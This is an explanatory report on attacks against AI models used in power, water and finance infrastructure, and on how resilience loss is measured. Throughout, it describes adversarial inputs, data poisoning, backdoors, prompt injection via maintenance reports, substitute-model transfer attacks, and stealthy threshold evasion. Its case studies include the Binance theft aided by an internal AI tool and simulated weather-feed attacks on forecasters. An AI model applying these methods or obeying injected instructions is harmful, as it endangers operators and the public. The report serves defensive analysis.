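# Attacks on AI systems in critical infrastructure and their effects on resilience

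## What AI does in infrastructure and how resilience is measured

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as power, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. Most of it depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Examples include a controller that starts a pump when a tank runs low and the screen on which an operator watches the tank. Faults in OT can have physical consequences, such as sewage spilling into a river or a transformer overheating.

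Operators have been adding AI components to infrastructure systems for years. These components are learned models that forecast, detect, control or advise. Each one gives attackers a new target, because someone who can corrupt what the model learns or reads may be able to disrupt the service without taking control of the physical equipment. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) distinguish this danger from attackers' own use of AI, for example to map a utility's network before breaking in. Attackers who use AI may target equipment that contains none, whereas an attack on AI always targets an AI component, possibly with ordinary tools.

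### The four jobs

Most of the well-documented deployments are in electricity. In 2024, Crichton and colleagues searched government reports and research literature and found no current example of AI in the water sector's OT. They thought the depth of AI use was hard to assess in any sector. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), sorts grid AI into detection, prediction, optimization and control, and business and customer uses. These categories closely match the four jobs of forecasting, detecting, controlling and advising, since many of the business tools answer people's questions.

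Grid operators need forecasts because supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and generation must be arranged in advance. *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*, from Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), describes Quartz Solar, a forecasting tool NESO developed with the non-profit Open Climate Fix. The tool combines satellite images with weather data to predict solar output up to 36 hours ahead, and updates the prediction every minute. The control room uses the predictions to decide how much spare capacity to hold in reserve in case supply falls short. Open Climate Fix says the tool has halved forecast errors, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025), and NESO puts the savings at about £30 million a year. On 8 July 2025 solar output reached 14,023 megawatts,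 40% of the country's electricity at that time, so a 10% forecast error would have been about 1,400 megawatts.

ERCOT, the grid operator that manages 90% of Texas's electric load, runs two machine-learning forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible customers. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages the results of seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces the effect of any single model's error, but it would help much less if the data feeding all seven were wrong.

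Utilities have good reason to rely more on AI tools. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reported that AI saved two American power companies $20 million through better dispatch (choosing which plants run) and up to $100,000 an hour through forecasting.

Detection means picking out readings that point to a fault or an intrusion. Some detectors learn from labelled examples of past faults. Others learn only what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it, so they can catch events that nobody has labelled. Stewart and colleagues write that utilities in California combine sensors with models that look for fire danger near power lines, and can switch off a line when the reading is high. A false alarm there leaves customers without power, though a missed alarm could do much more harm.

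Bad data can distort electricity prices even without an attacker. ERCOT staff traced most anomalies in real-time market prices to faulty inputs to the dispatch software. The rule-based checks now in use are slow, and some errors could go undetected for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a machine-learning detector to find such errors sooner.

In the third job, controlling, the model's output acts directly on the equipment. Researchers have studied reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, for tasks such as running batteries and switching lines. Stewart and colleagues report that utilities remain cautious about giving AI control of the grid, and one common compromise is for a neural network to propose an action that a conventional physics-based calculation then checks. One exception is Entergy Louisiana, whose system uses smart-meter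 data to predict which transformers are close to failing and can send crews or reroute power. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes. The four jobs describe what a component does at a given moment, so one product may do several of them, as this system does by both detecting and controlling.

The use of AI to advise staff has changed fastest. In October 2024 Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT) among the reported uses. By September 2025 Stewart and colleagues had described a pilot at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, and by mid-2026 the system was in daily production. It helps staff review requests to take power plants and lines out of service. More than 700 new requests arrive each day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts'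 time. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, describes a set of language-model agents that analyse over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, answer questions about operating procedures and monitor for emerging problems. Human reviewers make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, and reports its speed but not how often it misses problems. The account is therefore good evidence that operators use such agents but weak evidence of their reliability.

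Adoption is patchier elsewhere. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance work, but that uneven or unauditable outputs were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is also a security problem, because such a utility would struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

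### Where the models sit

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which divides it into layers, from sensors and valves at the bottom to office computers at the top. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It recommends ways to contain the risk of AI and shows which kind of AI model to expect at each Purdue layer, covering both established and potential uses.

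| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Mostly a source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Lightweight pre-trained models that flag anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control software and operators' screens | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
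| 3: site-wide supervision | Plant-wide monitoring and archives of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate computers | Language models and agents for office work, and joint analysis of OT and business data |

Predictive models dominate levels 0 to 3. Language models mostly stay at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data copied out of the OT network. This separation limits the risk, since a model with no connection to a valve cannot open it, but a model's output can reach levels below the one where it runs. For example, an assistant on a business network that summarizes planned outages shapes what an operator two levels below believes about the grid.

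CISA and its partners warn that, at the lowest levels of the map, problems with a model that directly influences control can escalate before operators become aware of them. Manufacturers are moving more computing down to these levels. Stewart and colleagues cite Itron, a smart meter maker that is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that models can run at the meter itself. Some OT devices now come with AI built in and need an internet connection to work, which gives attackers another possible way in.

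### Ways to attack a model

An adversarial input is data that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a trained model give a wrong output. For example, an attacker might raise temperature readings by a degree or two before they reach a model that forecasts demand. The attack doesn't change the model, which would give correct answers again if it received correct data.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, so the trained model is faulty even when nobody tampers with its later inputs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can plant one in a model by poisoning its training data or by tampering with the finished model. A fault detector with a backdoor might perform well in every acceptance test but miss a real fault whenever a particular pattern appears in the signal.

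Prompt injection is an attack on language models. The attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, such as a maintenance report or an e-mail, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods the model with requests, or cuts off the data or computers it needs, so operators lose an output they rely on rather than receive a wrong one.

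Control engineers were studying false data injection, an attack closely related to adversarial inputs, well before learned models became common in plants. In this attack, the controller receives the true reading *y* plus a quantity *a* that the attacker has chosen. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of work on such attacks. An attacker can alter a learned model's input in the same way, by adding *a* to *y*, but chooses *a* differently because a learned model can have weak spots that have no counterpart in the physics of the plant.

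### Resilience and how to put a number on it

Whether this matters to the public depends on what happens to the service. Resilience is a system's ability to withstand a disturbance, keep essential service going and recover. In *Network Resilience*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) count more than 70 definitions of the term and group them into three families. Ecologists tend to focus on how large a shock a system can take before it shifts into a different state, while engineers tend to focus on how quickly it returns to normal. The third family concerns how well a society or an ecosystem adapts to shocks it has not experienced before.

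Robustness is narrower than resilience: it is the ability to withstand a disruption without losing function, and it leaves out what happens afterwards. A waterworks with a single, very sturdy pump that takes a month to replace is robust but not very resilient, while one with a weaker pump and a spare that starts within minutes is less robust but more resilient. The distinction matters more than usual here because machine-learning researchers call a model robust when its output stays correct under altered inputs. A service can get through an attack on a fragile model if staff notice and switch to a fallback, the manual or conventional method that replaces the AI. It can also fail with a very robust model if the computer running the model goes down and nobody remembers how to do the job by hand.

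To measure resilience, engineers usually plot service over time. Let Q(t) be the share of normal service delivered at time t, so that Q = 1 means full service and Q = 0 means none. If a disturbance begins at t₀ and full service returns at t₁, the resilience loss is

L = ∫ [1 − Q(t)] dt, taken from t₀ to t₁.

Resilience loss is the area between the line of normal service and the curve of actual service. Bruneau and colleagues introduced the measure for earthquakes and used Q for the quality of the infrastructure. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) redefines Q as the quality of the service. This suits attacks on AI better because a manipulated model can cut off service to a district while every cable and pump remains intact.

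Suppose an attack cuts a service to 60% of normal for two hours, and the service then recovers steadily over the next four. The loss in the first two hours is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 hours of full service. During the recovery, the shortfall shrinks in a straight line from 0.4 to zero, so the loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 hours. Customers lose 1.6 hours of full service in total, as much as they would in a complete outage lasting an hour and 36 minutes.

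Some engineers prefer a ratio, such as the one in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026), which divides the area under the actual curve by the area under the expected curve. Over the six hours of the example, the ratio is 4.4 / 6, or about 0.73. Over a full day, the same event gives 22.4 / 24, or about 0.93, so a ratio means little unless its author states the period. Both measures also depend on what counts as normal. Demand for power is far lower at four in the morning than at the evening peak, and the expected curve has to reflect that.

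The area alone doesn't show how deep or how long a disruption was. A 10% shortfall lasting 16 hours also comes to 1.6, though its effects would be very different from those of a blackout. For this reason *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions on metro systems, reports magnitude, duration and rate alongside the area. In the worked example, service drops by 40 percentage points, stays below normal for six hours and recovers at 10 points an hour. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) uses the size of the drop to indicate how well the system absorbed the shock, the slope to indicate how fast it recovered, and the area to indicate the two combined. None of these measures shows who lost service, and they may give a hospital no more weight than a car wash. Service at 60% could mean low water pressure for everyone or no water for four households in ten.

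### Direct and indirect effects

A direct effect is harm to the service an AI component supports, caused either by acting on the component's wrong output or by losing its output. For example, if an altered reading makes a learned controller treat a nearly empty water tank as full, the pumps stay off and customers lose water.

An indirect effect occurs through something else, such as another infrastructure, the behaviour of operators or a slower recovery. The 2003 blackout across much of Italy shows how this can happen, although it did not involve AI. Liu and colleagues report that 110 trains and every flight in the country were cancelled, and 30,000 rail passengers were stranded. The railways' own equipment was intact but had lost power. An attack on an AI model that helps run a grid could strand passengers in the same way, even if no railway computer were attacked.

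AI can also affect resilience through the people who work with it, though this is less visible. CISA and its partners list false alarms that distract operators and lead to further human error, and models so opaque that staff take longer to find the fault and recover. The formula counts a slower recovery as a larger loss. If confusion about what the AI had done extended the recovery in the worked example from four hours to eight, the triangle would double to 1.6 and the total loss would rise to 2.4 hours, even though service never fell any lower.

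Some harm does not appear on the curve, at least at first. Infrastructure runs with safety margins, such as the reserve that NESO holds in case supply falls short. If an attacker makes a solar forecast read too high, the control room buys less reserve than it should. On an afternoon when other plants have output to spare, no customers lose power, so Q(t) remains at 1 and the resilience loss is zero. But the grid is less protected. If a large power station then fails, a fault that the usual reserve would have covered may force load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

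An attacker may try to avoid raising any alarm, which Anand and colleagues call a stealthy attack. In the systems they review, a detector compares each reading with a plant model's prediction and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep the difference below it, and the operator cannot simply lower the threshold, because that would cause more false alarms. In their example, a model of seven connected water tanks, the operator measures the level in the first tank, but the quality of service depends on the level in the sixth. Their analysis mostly assumes an attacker who knows the whole system, which is a worst case because real intruders usually know less.

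The terminology adds to the difficulty. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends the name "performance curve" over the more common "resilience curve" because the curve plots performance. Each curve covers only one event, so to detect a lost margin, engineers have to estimate what would happen in events that have not occurred. For instance, they can simulate the same equipment failures with the uncorrupted forecast and again with the corrupted one, then compare the losses.

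## What an attacker must reach, and what has happened in practice

To attack an AI component, someone has to feed the model a false reading, a corrupted training record, a hidden instruction, or more requests than it can handle. This may not require breaking into the control room, because much of these models' input comes from elsewhere. The difficulty depends mainly on which of the model's connections the attacker can use and how much the attacker knows about the model.

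### Points of access

Outside data feeds are the furthest from the equipment. Quartz Solar, the British forecasting tool, reads satellite images and weather data that other organisations collect. The utility may have little say in how well a supplier protects its feed. An attacker would have to break into the supplier's computers or the connection to the utility, but would not need access to the utility's network. The attacker would also need to know which feed the model uses and which way a false value would push the output. Some feeds don't require a break-in. A traffic model that estimates congestion from drivers' phones accepts data from anyone with a phone, and a factory alters the data behind a demand forecast whenever it changes how much power it uses.

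Sensors and the networks that carry their readings usually belong to the operator, who can lock the cabinets and encrypt the links. But the sensors may be spread along hundreds of kilometres of pipe or power line, and smart meters sit on customers' premises. An attacker needs either physical access to a device or a position on the network between the device and the model. This route also takes more knowledge, because the readings have to be consistent with one another. If a falsified gauge shows a tank filling while the flow meter shows no water going in, a simple rule can catch the contradiction. To avoid this, the attacker has to alter several readings and understand the process that connects them.

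Attacking through documents takes the least technical skill. Anyone who can send an e-mail or file a maintenance report can include hidden instructions for a language model that reads these documents. The operator decides what the model reads and what it may do afterwards, but cannot control what outsiders write.

A model's supplier controls its training data, the finished file and the updates. Breaking into a careful supplier is hard, and the attacker has to learn how it builds and delivers its software, but one successful attack could reach every customer.

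The last point of access is the model's own interface, through which staff and other programs send requests and receive answers. Either the operator or the cloud company that hosts the model controls it. An attacker typically needs a stolen password or an employee's infected computer to reach it. The attacker needs little prior knowledge, because anyone who can send requests can experiment and see the answers.

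### What the attacker must know

Security researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's design and its parameters, the numbers set during training. The attacker can then calculate how much a slight change to each input would move the output, and so find the most damaging small change. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model and has at most its answers. Many real cases would fall in between, such as when a supplier's brochure names the type of model and the data it uses.

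A black-box attacker with access to the interface can estimate the same sensitivities by querying the model. For a forecasting model with 200 inputs, this takes 201 requests, one with the original data and one for each input with only that input changed. The operator can make this harder by limiting the number of requests or by watching for long runs of nearly identical ones.

An attacker with no access to the interface can build a substitute, a separate model trained to do the same job on similar data. For demand forecasting, this data is often easy to find because many grid operators publish past demand and weather records are public. The attacker works out a harmful change to the inputs on the substitute, unobserved, and then uses it on the real model. This technique, which researchers call transfer, often works because models trained for the same task tend to respond to their inputs in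 similar ways. For example, any competent model of summer demand in a hot region will forecast higher demand when the temperature reading rises.

A little algebra shows why the substitute needn't be very good. Suppose the real model reads inputs *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, and the attacker adds a small amount *a*ᵢ to each. The output then moves by approximately

Δ = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*a*ₙ,

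where *g*ᵢ is the model's sensitivity to input *i*. If no input may change by more than ε, a white-box attacker who wants a higher output adds ε wherever *g*ᵢ is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so that every term pushes the same way. To do this the attacker needs only the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. Take ten inputs of equal importance, and a substitute that gets eight of the signs right. Eight terms push the output up and two pull it down, for a net effect of six, or 60% of what the white-box attacker would achieve. Someone guessing the signs at random would get five right on average and achieve nothing.

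The approximation holds only for small changes. Transfer also tends to fail when the two models process their data differently, for example if the real one averages readings over an hour before using them. Pushing a forecast upwards is much easier than making it produce a particular number. An attacker who can't see the real model's output may never learn whether the attack worked.

An operator can't rely on keeping a model secret, because an attacker can use a substitute model to make up for part of what they don't know about the original. But even an attacker with a perfect copy can't attack the original unless they can alter its inputs, training data or software.

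### Attacks made with AI in 2026

In the best-documented attacks on infrastructure in 2026, the attackers used AI. In August, five US agencies (the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency) issued a joint warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is a local controller at level 1 of the Purdue model. According to the agencies, hackers were searching the internet for exposed or poorly protected Siemens controllers and using AI to write scripts to exploit them. The scripts were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and could read and change a controller's data and program. The most heavily targeted sectors included energy, water, chemicals and food.

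The attackers in this campaign used AI as a programming aid, which cut the time and expertise needed to attack a controller. But the controllers were conventional, and so were the recommended protections: taking them off the internet, installing security updates, strengthening passwords and watching for unusual connections.

The agencies judged that the hackers were probably exploring their targets and refining their methods to prepare for later disruption, but did not name a culprit. Two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had disclosed intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian hackers and the same general class of device, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in some towns the hackers changed the water pressure and officials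 told residents to boil their water as a precaution. It also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, with no effect on the wider supply.

The public accounts don't attribute all of this to AI. The agencies tied AI-written scripts to reconnaissance and testing on Siemens controllers, but that doesn't establish that such scripts changed the water pressure anywhere. Much about the British case remains unknown, including which devices the hackers reached. Experts told Sabin that AI had mostly made existing weaknesses quicker to exploit and had not fundamentally changed how hackers break into these systems.

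Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, gave ten AI models information about potential targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the researchers made 2,520 attempts at complete plans, and three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of theirs. Three others that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%, and the best American model with downloadable weights succeeded in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the differences hard to interpret, and a plan is not yet a working attack. Frenos also sells services to operators worried about attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. Still, the results suggest that planning a direct attack on industrial equipment is becoming easier, which matters for whether anyone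 would bother to attack the AI instead.

### The Binance theft

Confirmed attacks on AI components are much harder to find. The water and controller intrusions don't qualify, since neither the agencies nor the news reports identify a model among the targets. The nearest large case of 2026 comes from finance. On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, with help from one of the exchange's own AI tools.

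Binance published its findings five days later. According to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), in June an employee on the team that develops the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded software that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the employee's credentials, but by then the hackers had learned what this employee and others on the team did.

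In September the hackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. The engineer interviewed for a job at a company that didn't exist, then downloaded malicious code. The hackers had presented the code as a coding test, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

On 20 October, working from the second engineer's computer, the attackers used an AI tool that Binance had built or deployed for internal use to help them gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers. In four minutes they moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets, then took bitcoin and other currencies. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Reuters reports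 that Binance had to devise new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations, which slowed the response. By 3 November about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

Reuters does not report what the AI tool did or how the attackers got it to do it. They might have fed it hidden instructions or altered it, which would be an attack on the model itself. Or they might have used it as the engineer could, asking for information or actions that the engineer's account allowed, in which case the model worked as designed. The transfers resembled this second possibility, because the attackers submitted withdrawals through a service that could already approve them. Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that the secret keys to any wallet had leaked.

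Making a model harder to fool would help against hidden instructions but do little against an intruder logged in as a trusted employee. Limiting what the AI tool can reach would help in both cases.

Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, has argued that this tool was the only new part of the operation. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps: tampered software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI, but Segal thinks they have neglected the question of how hackers can exploit the AI their victims already use. He called the theft the first large incident in which that question has come up in the public record.

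The first half of the argument is well supported. Researchers and officials had warned for years about North Korean hackers using fake job interviews. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, emphasizes AI more, because the employee in June had been trying to install an AI coding tool ("vibe coding" means having AI write software from plain-language requests). But the employee downloaded a tampered copy of a conventional programming tool, and an advertisement for any popular program could have been the bait.

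Segal's claim that this is the first large public case is harder to check, because it is one outside expert's judgement and not the result of a count. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that the attackers needed the tool. They already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached the wallet developers some other way, perhaps more slowly. Earlier cases may also have gone unrecognised, given the poor records of AI activity that Wilden's expert described. The small number of public cases is therefore some evidence, but not very strong evidence, that such attacks have been uncommon so far.

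Binance is at most a borderline case of critical infrastructure. Finance is on the usual list, and the exchange suspended deposits and withdrawals for all its customers while it checked its systems, which is a loss of service on the resilience curve. But infrastructure is critical only if its failure would seriously harm the public. A bank or card network that stopped for a day would leave people unable to buy food or pay wages. Few people depend on a cryptocurrency exchange in that way, and Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses. Binance also runs no industrial machinery such as pumps or transformers, so the theft is no evidence that anyone can damage physical equipment through an AI tool.

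The route through the company is more widely relevant, because utilities also employ engineers with privileged access, and some are giving their staff AI assistants connected to internal systems. Segal pointed out a further weakness, unrelated to AI, that utilities would share. An employee who ran a suspicious file during a job interview can't report it without admitting to job-hunting on a company laptop, and so has a reason to keep quiet. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance, but any delay in reporting gives intruders more time to explore.

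### Why not attack the equipment directly?

One objection is that someone who can do all this doesn't need to attack the AI. A hacker inside a water company's network could stop the pumps directly, which is simpler and more certain than falsifying a tank reading and hoping that a model will stop them. The events of 2026 support this objection, since the hackers who reached American water systems interfered with the equipment, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they looked for a model to deceive.

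One reply is that the two attacks need different access. Operators guard the commands that open valves and trip breakers, but a weather feed or a supplier's data may pass through several organisations that don't think of themselves as part of the power system. An attacker who can't reach a grid's control room might be able to reach one of those organisations.

This reply is plausible for a large grid operator with a well-defended control network, but much weaker for a small water utility. The five agencies issued the August advisory because many controllers are open to the internet, some with default passwords or none. They add that owners may not realise this when an outside contractor has remote access to the equipment. Where controllers are so poorly protected, the data feeds can hardly be easier to reach, and attacking the controllers directly does more damage. Attack scripts are also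 becoming easier to write, which strengthens the objection. The reply therefore depends on the plant, and it grows stronger as operators secure their controllers, because the data is then a more attractive target by comparison.

A false forecast or a bad recommendation looks like an ordinary error, so an attacker who causes one may escape notice and be able to try again. Staff investigate when a pump stops for no apparent reason, but they may well do nothing about a wrong forecast, because forecasts are often wrong.

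An attacker who biases a grid's forecasts can make supply shortfalls much more likely while each individual error still looks ordinary. Suppose that forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 megawatts, and that the control room holds 600 megawatts in reserve to cover them. Supply then falls short by more than the reserve about 2.3% of the time. If an attacker shifts every forecast by 300 megawatts in the dangerous direction, the shift uses up much of the safety margin and raises that chance to about 16%, seven times as high.

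If the operator keeps records, a bias hidden in ordinary forecast error will show up over time. Over 16 independent forecasts, the average error of a model no one has tampered with would typically stay within about 75 megawatts of zero (300 divided by the square root of 16), so an average of 300 would stand out. Staff might blame the model or the weather service rather than an intruder, but they would correct for the bias either way. Hiding in ordinary error therefore suits an attacker who strikes once, on a day when the grid is already short of power, better than one who wants to do damage for months.

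The best choice of attack also depends on the attacker's goal. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that infrastructure attracts state-backed hackers because even a small disruption is highly visible. An attacker who wants publicity would do better to shut down a pump than to subtly distort a forecast. Distorting a forecast makes more sense for someone who wants to avoid blame or to profit from the resulting change in electricity prices.

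An attacker could also use the AI to reach the equipment, so the choice between them assumed in the objection is unnecessary. At Binance, the AI tool was a step toward the systems that controlled the money. An intruder at a utility could similarly use an assistant with access to engineers' computers or network records.

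## False inputs to forecasting models

People use more electricity for heating on cold days and for cooling on hot ones, so a model that forecasts demand uses predicted temperatures along with past demand, the hour and the day of the week. The temperatures often arrive over the internet from a commercial weather service. If an attacker changes them on the way, the error passes into the next day's plan for the power stations.

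### From a weather feed to a shortage

Grid operators do much of their planning for which power stations to run a day ahead, using a calculation called unit commitment. They look for the cheapest set of stations that can meet forecast demand in every hour, plus a reserve. Each station has a minimum and a maximum output, can change its output only so fast, and has to stay on or off for some hours after each switch.

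The next day, a second calculation, economic dispatch, divides the actual demand among the stations that are running. It doesn't use the false temperatures, but a large station that the plan left off may take hours to start. If the running stations can't meet demand in the meantime, the operator may have to shed load.

Call the forecast F, the true demand D and the reserve r, as a share of the forecast. The shortage is then

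S = D − (1 + r) × F,

or zero if that comes out negative. Suppose true peak demand is 9,000 megawatts (MW) and an attacker pushes the forecast down to 8,000. With a 3% reserve the operator has 8,240 MW ready, so 760 MW is missing, or 8.4% of demand, unless imports or fast-starting plant cover it. If the shortage lasts two hours, the resilience loss is 0.084 × 2, or about 0.17 hours, the same as a ten-minute blackout of the whole system. The formula also shows how much error the reserve can absorb. Nobody loses power until the forecast drops below 9,000 / 1.03, or about 8,738 MW, an error of 2.9%.

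An attack that raises the demand forecast mainly costs the operator money. If the operator expects 10,000 MW and only 9,000 MW is needed, power stations can reduce their output and customers keep their supply. But the operator has paid to start plant it didn't need, and some stations burn more fuel per unit of electricity because they are running well below full output. On a quiet night, the running stations' combined minimum output may exceed demand, but the operator can usually export the surplus or switch off some generation.

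### The Swiss-load study

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) ran an early simulation of this whole chain in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*. They trained three kinds of neural network to predict demand, using hourly Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017 and day-ahead weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. They then fed the demand forecasts into a simulated power system with seven generators, a total capacity of 11,900 MW and a 3% reserve. Demand was mostly between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. The simulation had no network limits, so power could flow from any generator to any customer.

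The simulated attacker could change only the temperatures, and knew the general type of model but not its parameters. The attacker used a substitute model in one version of the attack and queried the real model in the other. With temperature changes of up to 4°F (2.2°C), the average percentage error rose as follows.

| Forecaster | Correct temperatures | Attack through a substitute | Attack through queries |
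|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

On most days, a 3% reserve covers the normal forecast errors but not the errors under attack. Even a 1°F change moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours. The substitute model did well partly because it was trained on the same data as the real model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller or different data set could weaken the attack.

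They then lowered the forecasts throughout ten weeks of simulated operation. Load shedding followed on 19 of the 70 days (27.14%) with the substitute and 22 days (31.43%) with queries. It probably didn't happen more often because stations add capacity in large blocks (one in the simulation had 1,500 MW), so the plan often included more capacity than the false forecast required.

On 90.0% and 85.71% of days respectively, the running generators couldn't raise their output as fast as demand rose. This happened when the false forecast made a steep morning rise in demand look more gradual. The results include no comparable figure for correct forecasts, so it is unclear how many of these failures the attack caused.

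When the attacker raised the forecasts instead, the extra cost on some days was four or five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. If that is the total for the day, it adds roughly a fifth to a normal day's operating cost.

A follow-up study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added the network. Its test grids had 14 and 118 junctions, limits on every line and a separate forecast for each local load. Installed capacity was more than one and a half times the yearly peak, and correct forecasts never led to load shedding. On the smaller grid, an attacker who knew the layout and could change the temperature data by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 days. Altering a single local forecast was enough on more than 40 days. The spare capacity didn't prevent this because a station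 that is switched off can't supply power at short notice, and the lines may not have room for power from a distant one.

### What the simulation leaves out

Real operators have several ways to close a gap like the 760 MW one, but the 2019 simulations include few of them. Neither paper measures how much these methods would help, though some arithmetic gives a rough estimate.

Imports could cover the whole shortage. Switzerland has strong grid connections to its neighbours, and 760 MW is a modest amount to buy if they have it to spare. They may not on a very cold evening, when demand is high across the region, or if they planned from the same false weather forecast.

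Corrections during the day would probably help just as much. If the attacker lowered the forecast for every hour, demand would already be well above it at seven in the morning. Staff would then have about five hours before a midday peak, which is ample time to start hydropower or gas turbines but may be too short for a cold coal plant. Switzerland gets more than half its electricity from hydropower, and many of its dams can start generating within minutes, whereas the simulation took its generators' limits from a textbook. With enough fast-starting generators, the attack would raise costs but wouldn't cut off anyone's power. However, an attacker could give staff less warning by lowering the forecast only for the peak.

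Averaging several forecasts, as ERCOT does with its seven models, helps only if the models use different inputs. If one of the seven uses the corrupted feed and its forecast is 1,000 MW too low, the average is low by about 143 MW, which the reserve in the example can cover. Staff would also see that one model was far from the other six. If all seven use the same feed, the average could be low by the full 1,000 MW, and no model would stand out.

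The 3% reserve is also small for a grid operating alone. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must keep working after losing any single major element, which in the simulated system could be the 1,500 MW generator. With 1,500 MW in reserve, the operator in the example would have 9,500 MW ready, enough to meet the 9,000 MW peak. But the forecast error would have used up most of the reserve, so if that generator then failed, the grid would be 1,000 MW short.

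The study's load-shedding rate of roughly three days in ten therefore applies to an isolated grid with slow plant and a single source of weather data. The rate should be much lower on a well-connected grid, where most of the damage would be extra cost and lost margin.

### Forecasts after a blackout

A grid recovering from a blackout has far less backup than one operating normally. Crews may restart a local network as several microgrids, small sections with their own power supplies, and reconnect customers in stages. A demand forecast helps them decide how many customers to reconnect at each stage.

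Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, tested an attack on demand forecasts using a simulated network of 123 junctions that restarts as four microgrids. The attack changes only the few weather values, out of three days of hourly inputs, that most influence the forecast. They made a restoration plan from the false forecast and then checked whether it would work with the true demand.

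In the worst-hit microgrid, altering four values made the second stage fail and left 81% of demand without power. Six altered values cut off 22% of demand in another microgrid, and eight cut off about 1% in a third. The fourth restarted normally, apparently because its balancing sources had spare capacity or the altered load had little influence there.

The worst failure came from an error of only 0.8%. The plan assumed 2,822 kilowatts, and the true figure was 2,844. The same microgrid had handled a gap of 21 kilowatts without trouble in the first stage, but by the second stage its balancing sources were limited in how quickly they could increase their output.

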